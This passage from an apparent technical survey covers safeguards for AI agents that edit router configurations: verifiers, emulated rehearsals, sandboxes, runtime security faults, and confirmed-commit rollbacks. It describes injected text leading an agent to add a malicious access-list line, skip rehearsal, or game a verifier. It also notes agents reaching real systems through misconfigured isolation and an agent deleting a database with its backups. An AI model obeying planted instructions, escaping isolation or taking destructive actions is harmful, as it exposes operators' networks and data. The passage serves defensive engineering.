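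Coverage can't show that a configuration line is missing. *Astragalus* (2026) describes a system that repairs routing errors in data centres, using tests to find the faulty configuration lines. The system can't locate the fault when a router lacks the statement that announces a block of addresses, because there is no route for its tests to trace back to a line. Similarly, the checks for Error B exercise every line in BLOCK-WEB, but the error comes from the permit lines that the agent left out.

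### Sending the errors back to the model

A verifier's counterexamples can also help a language model correct its draft. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this loop, called COSYNTH, in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* GPT-4 writes a configuration, verifiers check it, and a script turns any errors into plain English for the next attempt. If the loop fails too many times, a person takes over.

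The researchers never built COSYNTH as a working system. They had no access to GPT-4's programming interface, so they simulated each call by pasting the script's messages into ChatGPT by hand. The first task was to translate a Cisco configuration into Juniper's language, with the original as the specification. The second was to configure seven routers so that several internet providers could reach a customer but not each other.

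To estimate how much work the loop saved, Mondal and colleagues divided the number of automatic prompts by the number a person had to write. The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and two human ones, for a ratio of 10. The seven-router task took 12 and two, for a ratio of 6. Both tasks ended with configurations that passed the checks. The ratio is an odd measure of success because, as they note, a near-perfect model would need fewer automatic corrections and so would have a lower ratio.

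The feedback didn't fix every error. In the seven-router task, GPT-4 had to write a filter that dropped any route carrying at least one of four labels, but its filter dropped only routes carrying all four. A counterexample from Batfish didn't help, and a person had to explain how to write the rule. GPT-4 also sometimes reintroduced errors it had already fixed.

Mondal and colleagues found that GPT-4 responded better to feedback about a single router than to feedback about the whole network. When they gave it a packet that violated the overall policy, it kept switching between wrong strategies. It did better once they specified what each router should do and checked the routers separately. For Error A, this suggests that telling the agent that line 10 matches before line 30 would work better than just reporting that 203.0.113.7 can still load the site.

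Later systems put the checker inside an agent's loop. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) used one that tests whether a configuration is valid YANG. Only a third of the model's first drafts were valid, but the loop corrected 87.5% of the invalid ones within five attempts. Of the configurations that passed, 76.92% ran without errors. The rest had problems that a syntax checker can't detect, such as inconsistent addresses or missing deny rules. Even with the checker, none of the model's results were accurate when it couldn't look up the existing topology and configurations. The 76.92% matches 10 successes in 13 trials, and another reported percentage matches 6 in 13, so the test may have been very small.

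Asadli and colleagues gave agents Batfish as a tool on the Cornetto scenarios, so the agents could check a draft at any point and see which requirements it had fixed, missed or broken. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the fix score from 18.6% to 20.0% and lowered the regression rate from 5.6% to 2.9%. For GPT-5 mini, it lowered the regression rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, but also lowered the fix score from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues think the feedback made GPT-5 mini more cautious.

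Asadli and colleagues switched the feedback off when they compared these agents with models without tools, so the average improvements reported earlier came from fetching files and editing in steps. With more steps, fix scores generally rose, but Qwen3.5-9B also broke more things.

The agents in this study had an advantage they wouldn't have on a real network, because Batfish checked their drafts against the same complete list of requirements that determined their final scores. A real operator's list would have gaps, so an agent that keeps editing until every check passes may settle on a change that violates a requirement missing from the list. A misled agent could also use the verifier's replies to find a version of the attacker's rule that passes.

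### When the model differs from the router

Batfish uses a model, written by programmers, of how R1's software interprets a configuration, and doesn't run the software itself. Brown and colleagues found that most inaccuracies in such models came from behaviour that vendors hadn't documented, such as what a router does with incoming routes when its configuration refers to a filter that doesn't exist. Differences between software versions, which people commonly blame, were rarely the cause.

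The misspelled list EDGE_IN raises the same question. If Batfish's model permits all traffic when a list is missing but R1 drops it all, Batfish could approve a change that takes the web server offline. Since 2019, Batfish's developers have run unusual configurations on emulated devices to find such differences. This has made the model much more accurate, but doesn't guarantee that it matches every router. Some checks depend less on these details. For instance, Batfish can detect that two devices have the same address even if its model of one router is slightly wrong.

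In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè and Apostolaki (2026) object that hand-written parsers like Batfish's are never checked against evidence from the operator's own network, so a parser error can silently affect every answer. The emulator tests partly answer this objection, but they check how a vendor's devices behave in general, and a particular network may still contain a combination that nobody has tested.

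### TypoNet

Hè and Apostolaki built TypoNet, which uses a language model to write a model of the network and then tries to prove that network model wrong. Large operators already keep a database of their devices, links, addresses and routing sessions, and TypoNet treats each record as a fact. Its Constructor component uses a language model to write general rules, such as "if the device at one end of a link is down, the other end can't forward traffic over it".

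A second component, the Detractor, searches for evidence that contradicts each rule, such as a recorded test in which traffic arrived despite the rule. It sends any counterexample back to the Constructor, which revises the rule. This repeats until a full round of checks finds no counterexamples. TypoNet also checks the rules against invariants such as loop freedom. Each rule can use only facts and rules that have already passed, so the model grows from simple statements about links to statements about whole paths.

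Once the rules are ready, questions are answered without a language model by a solver, which is conventional software that applies logical rules exactly. In one example, the question was what would happen if an operator took a core connection out of service. The solver found that video traffic would move to a backup link and suffer because that link is already dropping packets. Control traffic has no backup, so it would stop, which would also affect another switch further away. The solver applied 23 rules over 11 hops to get this answer. It answered four such questions correctly in 5 to 34 milliseconds each. A language model that received the same facts in one prompt answered only the simplest.

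Hè and Apostolaki built the rules on an emulated network of 515 devices and then moved them to one of 1,191.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Rules in the model | 128 (the language model wrote 121, people supplied 7) |
| Counterexamples found | 214 |
| One-time cost | 3 hours and $18.60 |
| Agreement with network behaviour not used in construction | 97.4% |
| Same, without the Detractor | 41% |
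| Deliberately wrong rules caught | 48 of 50 |
| Rules that needed no changes for the larger network | 118 of 128 |

The drop to 41% is the best evidence for the design. Without the Detractor, the language model still wrote plausible rules, but some never applied to any real state of the network. The test with wrong rules is less convincing because the researchers made those rules by changing part of a correct rule or reversing its direction, and a language model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Agreement of 97.4% still leaves some wrong predictions, and a single one about R1 could let a harmful change through.

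### Finding faults with TypoNet

To test whether the model helps agents with diagnosis, Hè and Apostolaki added rules that link faults to their symptoms. They then gave agents 96 incidents adapted from the NIKA benchmark and 40 healthy networks, and ran each test five times. The incidents used fault types and parts of the network that TypoNet hadn't seen when it learned the extra rules. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of accused devices that were faulty) with recall R (the share of faulty devices that the agent found):

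F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Agent and incidents | Without TypoNet | With TypoNet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all incidents | 0.672 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest incidents | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Sonnet 4.6, all incidents | 0.41 | 0.511 |
| Sonnet 4.6, hardest incidents | – | 0.83 |

In the hardest incidents, the symptom appears far from the fault. TypoNet helped most with these, roughly doubling Opus 4.8's score. When both models had TypoNet, the small Sonnet 4.6 did about as well on these incidents as GPT-5.6 Sol.

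In further tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent scored 0.710 when it received the rules as plain text, with no solver. The rules alone gave about 45% of the improvement from 0.672 to 0.757, so they were useful even when a language model did the reasoning. With randomly shuffled rules, the agent scored 0.55, well below its score without help. An operator should therefore expect a bad model of the network to make diagnosis worse.

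Without TypoNet, the GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 agents reported a fault on almost every healthy network. The tool cut these false alarms by a factor of two to three, but they still occurred on roughly a third to half of the healthy networks. Tseng and colleagues measured much lower rates with different agents and tickets, so the rate seems to depend heavily on how the agent works and what it is told to look for.

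All of these results are preliminary. They come from emulated networks, and no operator has reported using TypoNet to approve changes in production.

### Translating or reasoning

Hè and Apostolaki argue that language models should translate network records into rules and leave the complex reasoning to a solver, because people can check rules more easily than an agent's reasoning. If a rule is wrong, a counterexample identifies it and the Constructor can repair it. A mistake in an agent's long chain of reasoning is much harder to isolate, and later steps may build on it. The records of a large network also don't fit in a model's context window, whereas a solver can search them in milliseconds. Hè and Apostolaki therefore consider it a mistake to let agents handle everything from diagnosis to repair in critical networks.

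The first argument for more capable agents is that formal models are limited. Protogeros and colleagues note that existing verifiers cover only some protocols and describe complex behaviour inaccurately. An agent can investigate an unmodelled feature by reading a manual or running a test. Asadli and colleagues propose giving agents live routing tables and packet traces, because a verifier working from configuration files can't diagnose temporary faults or slow connections. A person or program also has to write the repair. TypoNet can work out the effect of adding line 5, but its published tests don't include writing the line.

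The evidence so far favours combining the two. Asadli and colleagues' agents reason about repairs and also call Batfish. In the TypoNet tests, a language model still inspected each incident and named the faulty devices. Its ability mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol without the tool scored higher across all incidents than Sonnet 4.6 with it. The results show that a tested network model and a solver help agents that reason, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

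When an agent has write access to R1, the software that decides whether a change is safe matters more than the software that diagnoses the problem. If an independent check stops the repair, a mistaken diagnosis may only waste time, but wrongly judging line 15 to be harmless opens the network. An operator can therefore let the agent diagnose problems freely and still require a solver to confirm the invariants before anything runs.

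### Out-of-date and incomplete models

A correct model can become wrong within hours if the network changes constantly. Hè and Apostolaki call a stale model worse than none, because it can certify a property that the live network no longer has. The gate's fingerprint of EDGE-IN guards against changes to that list, but other routers also affect who can reach the web server. If a colleague opens a second route into the company's network, traffic from 203.0.113.7 might bypass R1. The gate would need fingerprints of every configuration that the verifier used, and would have to repeat the check if any of them changed. Updating only the affected part of a model quickly and correctly is an open problem for TypoNet.

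TypoNet also leaves out devices that track connections, such as many firewalls and load balancers. Batfish models more of these devices. Hè and Apostolaki cite evidence that vendor-specific features cause over 30% of production failures, but their general rules don't cover these features. Reachability checks don't measure congestion, so a change could satisfy every invariant and still overload a link. A check of the finished configuration can also miss a loop or outage that occurs while routers are still applying the change.

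## Sandboxes for the change and for the agent

An engineer can see what happens while routers are still applying a change by trying it on an emulated network, an isolated copy that runs real or simulated router software. Engineers often call this copy a sandbox, and they use the same word for a restricted environment that limits which files, passwords and connections the agent's own program can use. An operator needs both, because the emulated network tests the change to EDGE-IN but can't stop the agent from skipping the test. The restricted environment does this by preventing the agent from reaching R1 without going through the gate.

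### Rehearsing a change

A rehearsal has four steps:

1. Software copies the list of devices and links, along with the current configurations. It starts a virtual router for each device, loads the configuration and supplies the routes that outside networks announce.
2. It waits until the routes stop changing, then records the forwarding tables and runs a set of tests.
3. It applies the edit, using exactly the text that the executor would send to the live router.
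4. It waits again, repeats the tests and compares the results with the earlier ones.

Virtual routers often can't load a production configuration unchanged. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar et al., 2024) describes the emulator used at ByteDance, which has to rename interfaces, remove an encryption command that would stop a routing protocol from starting, and lower the maximum packet size. Each edit makes the copy slightly different from the real network.

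### GraphCue

A language model can use rehearsals to correct its drafts. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (Qi, Yu and Huang, 2025) describes a system that does this for small networks running open-source routing software. GraphCue finds the most similar network in a library of working examples and adds that network's configuration to the model's prompt. The model writes a draft, and a separate program builds the network in containers (lightweight isolated environments), applies the draft and tests it.

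The program returns a pass or fail and a structured report covering the state of each interface, whether neighbouring routers have connected, and whether selected endpoints can reach each other. GraphCue turns each failure into an instruction for the next prompt. If two routers haven't connected, for example, the prompt specifies the neighbour settings they need. The program then rebuilds the network from scratch, so a failed draft can't affect the next test. The loop ends when a draft passes or after 20 tries.

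Qi and colleagues tested GraphCue on 628 networks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Version | Passed within 5 tries | Passed within 20 tries | Median time per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 54.0% | 88.2% | 6.5 s |
| Without the similar example | 38.0% | 71.8% | 7.8 s |
| Without the example or the structured prompt | 25.2% | 53.8% | 9.2 s |

All three versions used the test reports, and all three improved considerably between the fifth try and the twentieth. The example and the structured prompt also helped a lot, so a test report seems to help most when the model has a good starting point. The five-try figures are doubtful, however, because the paper reports elsewhere that only 36% of the full system's successes came within five tries, which would be about 32% of all cases instead of 54%.

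With other models, the full system's pass rate ranged from 83.2% for Llama 3.1 70B to 91.6% for GPT-4o. A pass means only that the required connections work. The reports don't cover connections that should be impossible, and Qi and colleagues leave broader checks and deliberately induced failures to future work.

### Copies of production networks

Large companies rehearsed network changes written by people long before language models could write them. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft emulator that runs real network device software in virtual environments joined by virtual links, using production configurations and real routing data. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017), Microsoft credited CrystalNet with helping to move the regional networks of its Azure cloud service to a new design without any incident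 that affected users.

Real router software needs a lot of memory. The vendors' virtual routers at ByteDance take between 1 and 16 gigabytes each, and *REAL* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of emulation impractical for large networks. Crescent uses less memory by copying all of ByteDance's core devices but only a sample of the others, which have standardised configurations. The copy contains thousands of devices, less than 2% of the company's total, and runs on four large servers.

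Crescent takes about an hour to start a copy, so ByteDance keeps several running. Connecting a device that isn't already in the copy takes about two minutes, routes settle within ten seconds of a typical change, and a full set of checks takes about a minute. An agent could wait that long before most changes to R1.

ByteDance introduced Crescent in the second half of 2020 and made it mandatory for critical changes around mid-2022. Incidents per thousand changes fell steadily over this period. Other improvements may have contributed, and the company had no comparable network without Crescent that would let it separate their effects.

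### Behaviour that only the real software shows

Among the ByteDance incidents caused by changes, 30% involved behaviour specific to one vendor's software, much of it undocumented. In one case, an engineer took a switch out of service by disabling a group of its routing sessions, and later re-enabled the group. The switch's software had silently deleted the lines that linked each session to the group's settings, and re-enabling the group didn't restore them. One session came back without a setting that made its path less attractive, so all the traffic moved to a single link and overloaded it.

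The two commands should have cancelled out, and a verifier built on that assumption would have found no difference between the configurations before and after. Crescent can catch this kind of error because it runs the vendor's own software and compares the routes after each command.

Problems can also arise when different vendors' routers interact. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, describe a case at Google in which one vendor's router sent an unusual but valid route announcement that crashed another vendor's routing software. Neither vendor was likely to find this problem by testing its own products, and a verifier with a single model of the protocol would miss it too.

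A verifier also has to support the features used in the configurations it checks. When Krentsel and colleagues gave Batfish 1,500 of Google's production router configurations, it failed to process any of them because they used features its model didn't support. A large operator might therefore prefer to run the real software, though Batfish may still work on a simpler network like R1's.

An emulated network has the opposite weakness, because a ping tests only one packet at a time. Krentsel and colleagues therefore combine the two methods by running the routers' software until the routes settle, extracting the resulting forwarding tables and analysing them with Batfish. The tables come from real software, and the analysis covers every packet that could use them.

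Even this result applies to the network in only one condition, such as when every link is working. Crescent regularly disconnects links and devices in its copy of the network to test other conditions. These tests found a border router whose missing setting would have caused a routing loop if particular links failed.

### What a copy still misses

Traffic load is the hardest thing to copy. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe *MirrorNet*, the emulator that Tencent, another Chinese internet company, uses for the network between its data centres. A single path in that network can carry hundreds of gigabits per second, but the emulator's virtual routers can handle only megabits. MirrorNet therefore runs a copy of the controller that chooses routes and gives it recorded traffic figures instead of sending real traffic. This shows which paths the controller would choose, but not what happens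 inside a router when too many packets arrive.

That would have mattered in the Rogers outage, where deleting a route filter overwhelmed the core. A rehearsal with a full set of internet routes would probably have shown the routes flooding the core. Whether the virtual routers also crashed would have depended on how much memory the engineers had given them, which could easily differ from what the real routers had.

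Hardware faults are also difficult to reproduce. Gao and colleagues list failing devices, unstable links and lost optical capacity among the causes of incidents that Crescent can't capture. Some newer emulators include more of the hardware. MirSwitch, described in *A Composable Emulation Framework for Whitebox Switches* (2026), can add optical components, and operators used it to troubleshoot 97.5% of 203 issues in one year. It can help reproduce a known hardware problem, but testing a change on virtual hardware won't reveal that a real cable is about to fail.

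Timing in the copy depends partly on the servers that run it. Gao and colleagues found that routes in the same network settled faster when the virtual routers were scattered at random across the servers, because no single server had to process most of the updates. A brief outage during a rehearsal is a useful warning, but its length is a poor estimate of how long customers would be offline.

The copy can't show how networks outside it would react to a change. An emulator can replay the routes that an internet provider announced yesterday, but it can't reproduce how the provider would respond to a new announcement from R1. The same problem arises when the copy leaves out part of a company's own network. Gao and colleagues estimate that CrystalNet's method of deciding where the copy can safely end would have missed about 60% of the incidents they studied.

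Similar parts of a network can also differ in ways nobody has noticed. Tencent divides its network into parallel sections, called planes, and once tested a maintenance procedure on one before repeating it on the others. The procedure worked on three planes but caused traffic loss on the fourth, where a configuration error made one router forward traffic by a different method. MirrorNet can now copy each plane separately.

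Finally, the live network keeps changing after someone copies it. ByteDance refreshes its copies once a day. On a network that changes once an hour, a copy refreshed daily would be about 12 changes behind on average, and up to 24 just before each refresh. More frequent refreshes are feasible, since replacing every configuration in ByteDance's copy takes about three and a half minutes. For R1, the rehearsal software should fetch the current EDGE-IN just before the test, and the gate's fingerprint check can catch any later edit.

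MirrorNet saves the state of the network every hour and records each change in between, so it can reconstruct the network as it was at any second. This lets engineers replay a past fault, and an operator could use the same records to test whether an agent's repair would have worked.

### Rehearsing the changes to EDGE-IN

Suppose the company copies R1, the web server and the management host into an emulated network. It also adds four test machines outside R1: a customer, an administrator at 192.0.2.10, the blocked address 203.0.113.7, and a stranger at 198.51.100.20. The tests would give these results:

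| Test | Before | Line 5 | Error B | Lines 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer loads the site | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Administrator logs in to 10.20.0.11 | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| 203.0.113.7 loads the site | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stranger logs in to 10.20.0.11 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

Error B is easy to see. If the administrator has a login session open when the change takes effect, the session freezes because BLOCK-WEB drops the next packet from 192.0.2.10. The line from the forged flood, which denies everything from 192.0.2.0/24, would fail the same test. The engineer learns about the lockout while the real R1 is still reachable.

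However, the test has to use the same route as a real administrator. Emulators usually give each virtual router an extra management connection so the test software can control it. A login over that connection would still work after Error B, and the rehearsal would wrongly show that administrators had access.

The injected line 15 shows up only in the last row, and only because someone thought to include a stranger from the right block of addresses. Line 15 admits 256 addresses out of about 4.3 billion. If the stranger's address were chosen at random, the chance of picking one that line 15 admits would be

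256 / 2³² = 1 / 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million

A comparison of routes wouldn't help either, because an access list filters packets without changing any route.

Deriving the test from the patch is more reliable. A verifier can search for a packet that the old EDGE-IN drops and the new one permits, and the emulated network can then send that packet. The approved line 5 yields no such packet because it only removes access, but line 15 yields many, such as a login attempt from 198.51.100.20. The attacker can't avoid this test by moving the rule to another position, because the search compares what the two lists do. The search would also flag intended access, such as the partner's access to port 8443.

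### Confining the agent's own process

A poorly isolated copy can also interfere with the real network. At ByteDance, the container software automatically gave a virtual router a route to the outside, and the router began sending log messages to the production log collector. The collector treated the router as a real device and reported many broken links. Operators spent a lot of effort tracing the false alarms. An agent reading the same logs might have started repairing links that weren't broken. ByteDance now removes the route and turns off log messages before it starts a copy.

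The agent's program needs isolation too, since planted text might lead the agent to skip the rehearsal and log in to R1 directly. The operator can run the program in a container or virtual machine with credentials that let the agent read telemetry, control the emulated network and submit drafts to the gate. The password for changing R1 stays with the executor, on another machine. The operator should also replace the passwords and keys in any configuration copied from R1, or the agent could find working credentials for the real router inside the virtual one.

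A firewall outside the agent's environment should block all connections to R1's management address. This also protects against accidents, because the virtual R1 has the same name and addresses as the real one, and a command meant for the rehearsal could reach the live network if the two were connected. Hè and Apostolaki apply a similar rule in TypoNet, which injects faults only into an emulated network and takes nothing from production except read-only data.

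The same firewall can limit the agent's outbound connections to the few services it needs, such as the language model, the telemetry store and the gate. The malicious logging tool described earlier would then have nowhere to send R1's configuration. However, the agent could still leak information through a permitted service. For example, if it can comment on tickets, a partner company might be able to read those comments.

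An operator can also create a new environment for each ticket and delete it afterwards. Deleting the environment removes any scripts or altered files an attacker left there, so they can't affect the next task. It doesn't clear the agents' shared memory, which has to survive between tickets to be useful. The operator also needs to store the record of the agent's actions elsewhere, or it will be deleted with the environment.

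### Faults in the software around the model

These limits work only if the software that enforces them works. A layer called the runtime sits between the model and the computer. It builds the prompts, reads the model's replies, starts the tools and checks permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of this layer in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on personal computers and can use their files, browser and stored passwords.

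The study started with the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and recovered the faulty code for 446 of them. The advisories rated 12 of these faults critical and 134 high in severity. The most common kind, with 77 cases, let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 let a file operation reach outside its permitted folder, 30 let an attacker insert commands, and 20 could make the agent send requests to addresses it should not contact.

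Faults like these can defeat a sandbox without any mistake by the model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a runtime looks up a tool's location outside the sandbox, so the restrictions never apply to it. A runtime might also run a plug-in's setup code before checking whether the plug-in is allowed to run. In one of the published advisories, the runtime copied a folder's name into the model's standing instructions, so whoever named the folder could write instructions for the agent. Device names could cause the same problem in a network agent.

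Zhang and colleagues also wrote rules to find such faults automatically. They tested the rules on 217 advisories they had not used to write them. Two widely used code scanners detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the faults with their standard rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new ones. These figures are generous, because any warning in a file that the developers later repaired counted as a detection, even if the warning was about something else.

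On the current version of OpenClaw, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged six (12%) to be correct. An operator could therefore use the rules to guide a manual review, but would waste a lot of time treating every warning as a fault.

The study covers one runtime, OpenClaw, whose developers had already disclosed the faults. The number of advisories doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than other runtimes, because a long list can also mean that many people are looking for problems. But a network agent's runtime does the same jobs as OpenClaw's, and all the parts of OpenClaw's runtime have the same privileges, so a fault in any of them can expose everything the agent can reach.

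This is a good reason to enforce the most important limits outside the runtime. If a firewall on another machine blocks the route to R1, a fault in the runtime's permission check can't open that route. But the firewall can also be faulty or misconfigured. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems when isolation was misconfigured.

An operator can check for this by running a script inside the agent's environment before the agent starts. The script tries to connect to R1, contact an outside address and read the executor's password. If any of these attempts succeeds, the agent doesn't start. The operator should repeat the check after every update to the runtime or the firewall, since an update to either could open a closed connection.

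## Watching the rollout and undoing it

A change that has passed every check and rehearsal can still disrupt traffic on the live network, because routers don't all switch to a new configuration at the same moment. The operator needs to apply the change in stages, measure the effect, and be able to undo it quickly. The agent also needs monitoring, because it keeps reading text and calling tools during the rollout.

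### Loops between two correct configurations

Suppose R1 sends traffic for the web server through a neighbouring router, R2. The company then connects R1 directly to the server and wants R2 to send its traffic through R1, so that engineers can retire R2's link to the server.

| | R1 sends the packets to | R2 sends the packets to |
|---|---|---|
| Before | R2 | The web server |
| After | The web server | R1 |

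Both arrangements work, but if R2 changes first, it passes packets to R1, which still passes them back. The packets circle until they reach their hop limit, and customers can't load the site. If R1 changes first, both routers briefly send packets straight to the server, and customers can still load the site.

Access lists can leave similar gaps. Suppose the team moves the block on 203.0.113.7 from R1 to a firewall behind it. If the team deletes line 5 from R1 before adding the firewall rule, the host at that address can load the site in the meantime. Adding the new rule first avoids this.

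Bilal and colleagues call the requirement transient safety and write it as

∀t ∈ [0, T] : I(xₜ) = 1

Here xₜ is the state of the network at time t, T is the end of the rollout, and I equals 1 when a state satisfies every invariant. A verifier that examines only the finished configuration checks x_T but none of the earlier states.

During a rollout, each of n routers can have either its old or its new configuration, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten routers. If the executor updates the ten routers one at a time, the network passes through only 11 of these, and a verifier can check them all beforehand. The executor still has to wait after each update, because routing protocols create more short-lived states while they settle.

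### One router first

In a staged rollout, the executor applies the change to one device, called the canary, and continues only if the measurements stay healthy. Bilal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which measurement to watch, what value triggers a rollback, and how quickly the system must respond. Otherwise an agent could explain away a bad reading.

Suppose the company has 12 edge routers in different cities, each protecting a copy of the web server with the same access list. The executor could add line 5 to R1, then to two more routers, and then to the remaining nine. Separate software would stop the rollout and restore the old list if any of these happened:

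- A test login from 192.0.2.0/24 to the management host fails.
- Completed customer requests fall more than 5% below the usual level for that hour.
- The web server still records requests from 203.0.113.7.
- R1 stops sending measurements.

Error A would meet the third condition, and Error B would meet the first two. The login test would also catch the line from the forged flood, even though that line makes the website faster.

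The wait between stages has to be long enough for a fault to appear. If a change breaks the site for a fraction p of customers, the number of customers needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a fault that affects 1% of customers, n is about 300 customers. A busy site might serve that many in a minute, while a site with ten customers an hour would need 30 hours. The operator should therefore count requests as well as minutes. Even after a long wait, the operator can miss a fault that appears only during the nightly backup.

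A staged rollout contains a bad route filter less well than a bad access list, because one router can spread the damage to others, as happened at Rogers. For routing changes, the neighbouring routers also need limits on the routes they accept.

Bilal and colleagues suggest dividing repairs into low-risk actions, which have a well-tested rollback procedure, and high-risk ones, such as broad policy changes. The operator would put this division in the policy that the gate enforces rather than in the agent's prompt, which the agent may ignore.

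### A change that expires unless someone confirms it

NETCONF has an optional feature, the confirmed commit, for changes that might cut off the person making them. The device applies the change and starts a timer. If it doesn't receive a second commit in time, it must go back to the earlier configuration, according to the passage of the NETCONF standard, RFC 6241, that Hansford (2013) quotes in *RFC Errata*. The default is 600 seconds, as Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains, but the client can choose another value:

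```
<rpc>
  <commit>
    <confirmed/>
    <confirm-timeout>120</confirm-timeout>
  </commit>
</rpc>
```

Suppose R1 supports this feature and the executor connects from outside, through 10.20.0.11, as the administrators do. With Error B, the rollout would go like this:

1. At 22:00, the executor applies BLOCK-WEB with a 120-second timer.
2. BLOCK-WEB replaces EDGE-IN. Customers lose the website, and the executor's session freezes.
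3. The executor tries to log in again and fails, so it can't confirm the change.
4. At 22:02, R1 restores EDGE-IN by itself, and customers and administrators can connect again.

Nobody has to diagnose the fault or reach the router. With the default timer, customers would have been offline for ten minutes. A shorter timer reduces the outage, but it must leave enough time for the tests to finish and the routes to settle.

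The device also reverts the change if the session that made it ends early. An option called "persist" turns this off, as Kent (2019) confirms in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a reply on the standard's mailing list. The change then lasts until the timer expires or someone cancels it. In Nokia's version, this option also sets a token for the pending change, so the executor can confirm it from a new login. This is a useful test because some firewalls block new sessions while letting existing ones continue.

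The timer protects the network only if the confirmation depends on the right tests. An executor inside the company's network could still reach R1 after Error B, so a simple script would confirm the change while every customer was offline. The executor should also check that the device offers the timer. Nokia's routers, for example, don't offer it if the operator has disabled the area that holds draft changes before a commit.

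Rollback timers on several routers can cause a loop if they expire in the wrong order. In the R1 and R2 example, if R1's timer expires before R2's, R1 goes back to sending packets to R2 while R2 still sends them to R1. The rollout avoided this loop by changing R1 first, so the rollback has to revert R2 first. The transient-safety condition must therefore hold during the rollback as well.

The confirmed commit doesn't protect against the injected line, line 15. After lines 5 and 15 go into EDGE-IN, the executor can log in, customers can load the site and 203.0.113.7 can't load it, so the executor confirms. The IETF, which publishes the standard, lists proposed wording in its *Errata Held for Document Update* under which a successful confirmation can't be reverted. An engineer would have to notice line 15 and remove it with another change. Even without a confirmation, the management host would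 have been open to 198.51.100.0/24 until the timer ran out, long enough for an intruder to log in and create an account.

### STRATUS and undo for agents

Agents that repair cloud services do more than edit configurations. For example, they can restart programs or move work between machines. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it and attempt a repair. Another agent undoes repairs that don't work.

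The system aims for a property called transactional no-regression. A transaction is a group of actions that the system keeps or undoes as a whole. If d(s) measures how unhealthy the service is in state s, then in simplified form the property is

d(s after the transaction) ≤ d(s before the transaction)

A failed repair should therefore leave the service no worse than it was. The system counts a repair as successful if the alerts have cleared, the components are healthy and test workloads run. If the repair fails, the undo agent reverses it so that the repair agent can try something else without interference from leftover changes.

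Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in ITBench and AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into running cloud services. Across several models, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. This is good evidence that undo helps an agent find a working repair, and undo also makes trial and error less dangerous. However, the tests used cloud software, and an undo command that works there may have no equivalent on a router.

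The property also depends on what d measures. Error B makes the service unhealthy, so the system would undo it. Line 15 triggers no alert and breaks no workload, so d stays the same and the property holds even though the management host is open to strangers.

Undo also has to restore the earlier state exactly, and nobody else may change the service in the meantime. In *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of two agents that interfere with each other while following their instructions. One is told to delete a virtual machine permanently, and the other to delete and rebuild it. The second agent deletes the machine first, so the first agent's command fails. The first agent keeps retrying until the rebuilt machine appears, and then deletes it.

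Li and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote STRATUS, are building CloudWeaver to prevent such conflicts before they reach the cloud provider. It intercepts each command, works out which resources the command affects and locks them. For example, while one agent is creating a machine in a subnet, another can't delete the subnet, but unrelated work continues. CloudWeaver also records why each agent made a change, so that an agent whose command fails can learn about the conflict instead of retrying blindly. The results are preliminary and come from a sample workload on Microsoft Azure.

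*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) also concentrates on checks before execution. Its agents restart faulty services and can express only seven kinds of action. A small program checks each proposed transaction and, if it rejects one, returns the broken rule to the agent. The agent gets up to three attempts.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) tests agents on networks through interfaces that range from basic commands to complete transactions. The higher-level interfaces made the agents more reliable and cheaper to run, but didn't change how often they harmed other users of the network. Agents that ran into problems usually gave up instead of causing damage, and separate routing tables for each customer limited what they could affect. The pilot had 20 runs per interface on the ordinary task and only four with faults, which is far too few to show that agents reliably fail safely.

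Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, finds that the evidence for practices such as undoing agents' actions comes mainly from software repositories and testbeds. No system in Bilal and colleagues' survey had an independently assessed rollback mechanism.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring EDGE-IN closes the hole that line 15 opened, but it doesn't reverse what happened while the hole was there. Several kinds of damage remain:

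- **Disclosed data.** If the intruder copied R1's configuration or a password, they still have it. The operator has to change the password and assume that the intruder knows the layout of the network.
- **Effects elsewhere.** Anything the intruder installed on the management host stays there. Customers' orders that failed during Error B don't complete themselves, and an email that the agent sent to a partner can't be recalled.
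- **Lost state.** A configuration file doesn't contain open connections or deleted logs. If the agent deleted a database along with its backups, as in the PocketOS case, there is nothing to restore.
- **Other people's work.** If a colleague edited R1 after the bad change, restoring the whole earlier configuration deletes that edit too.

Bilal and colleagues note that in services that keep several copies of their data, recovery may cause new errors, because replaying a log or changing which copy is in charge can disrupt the order of events.

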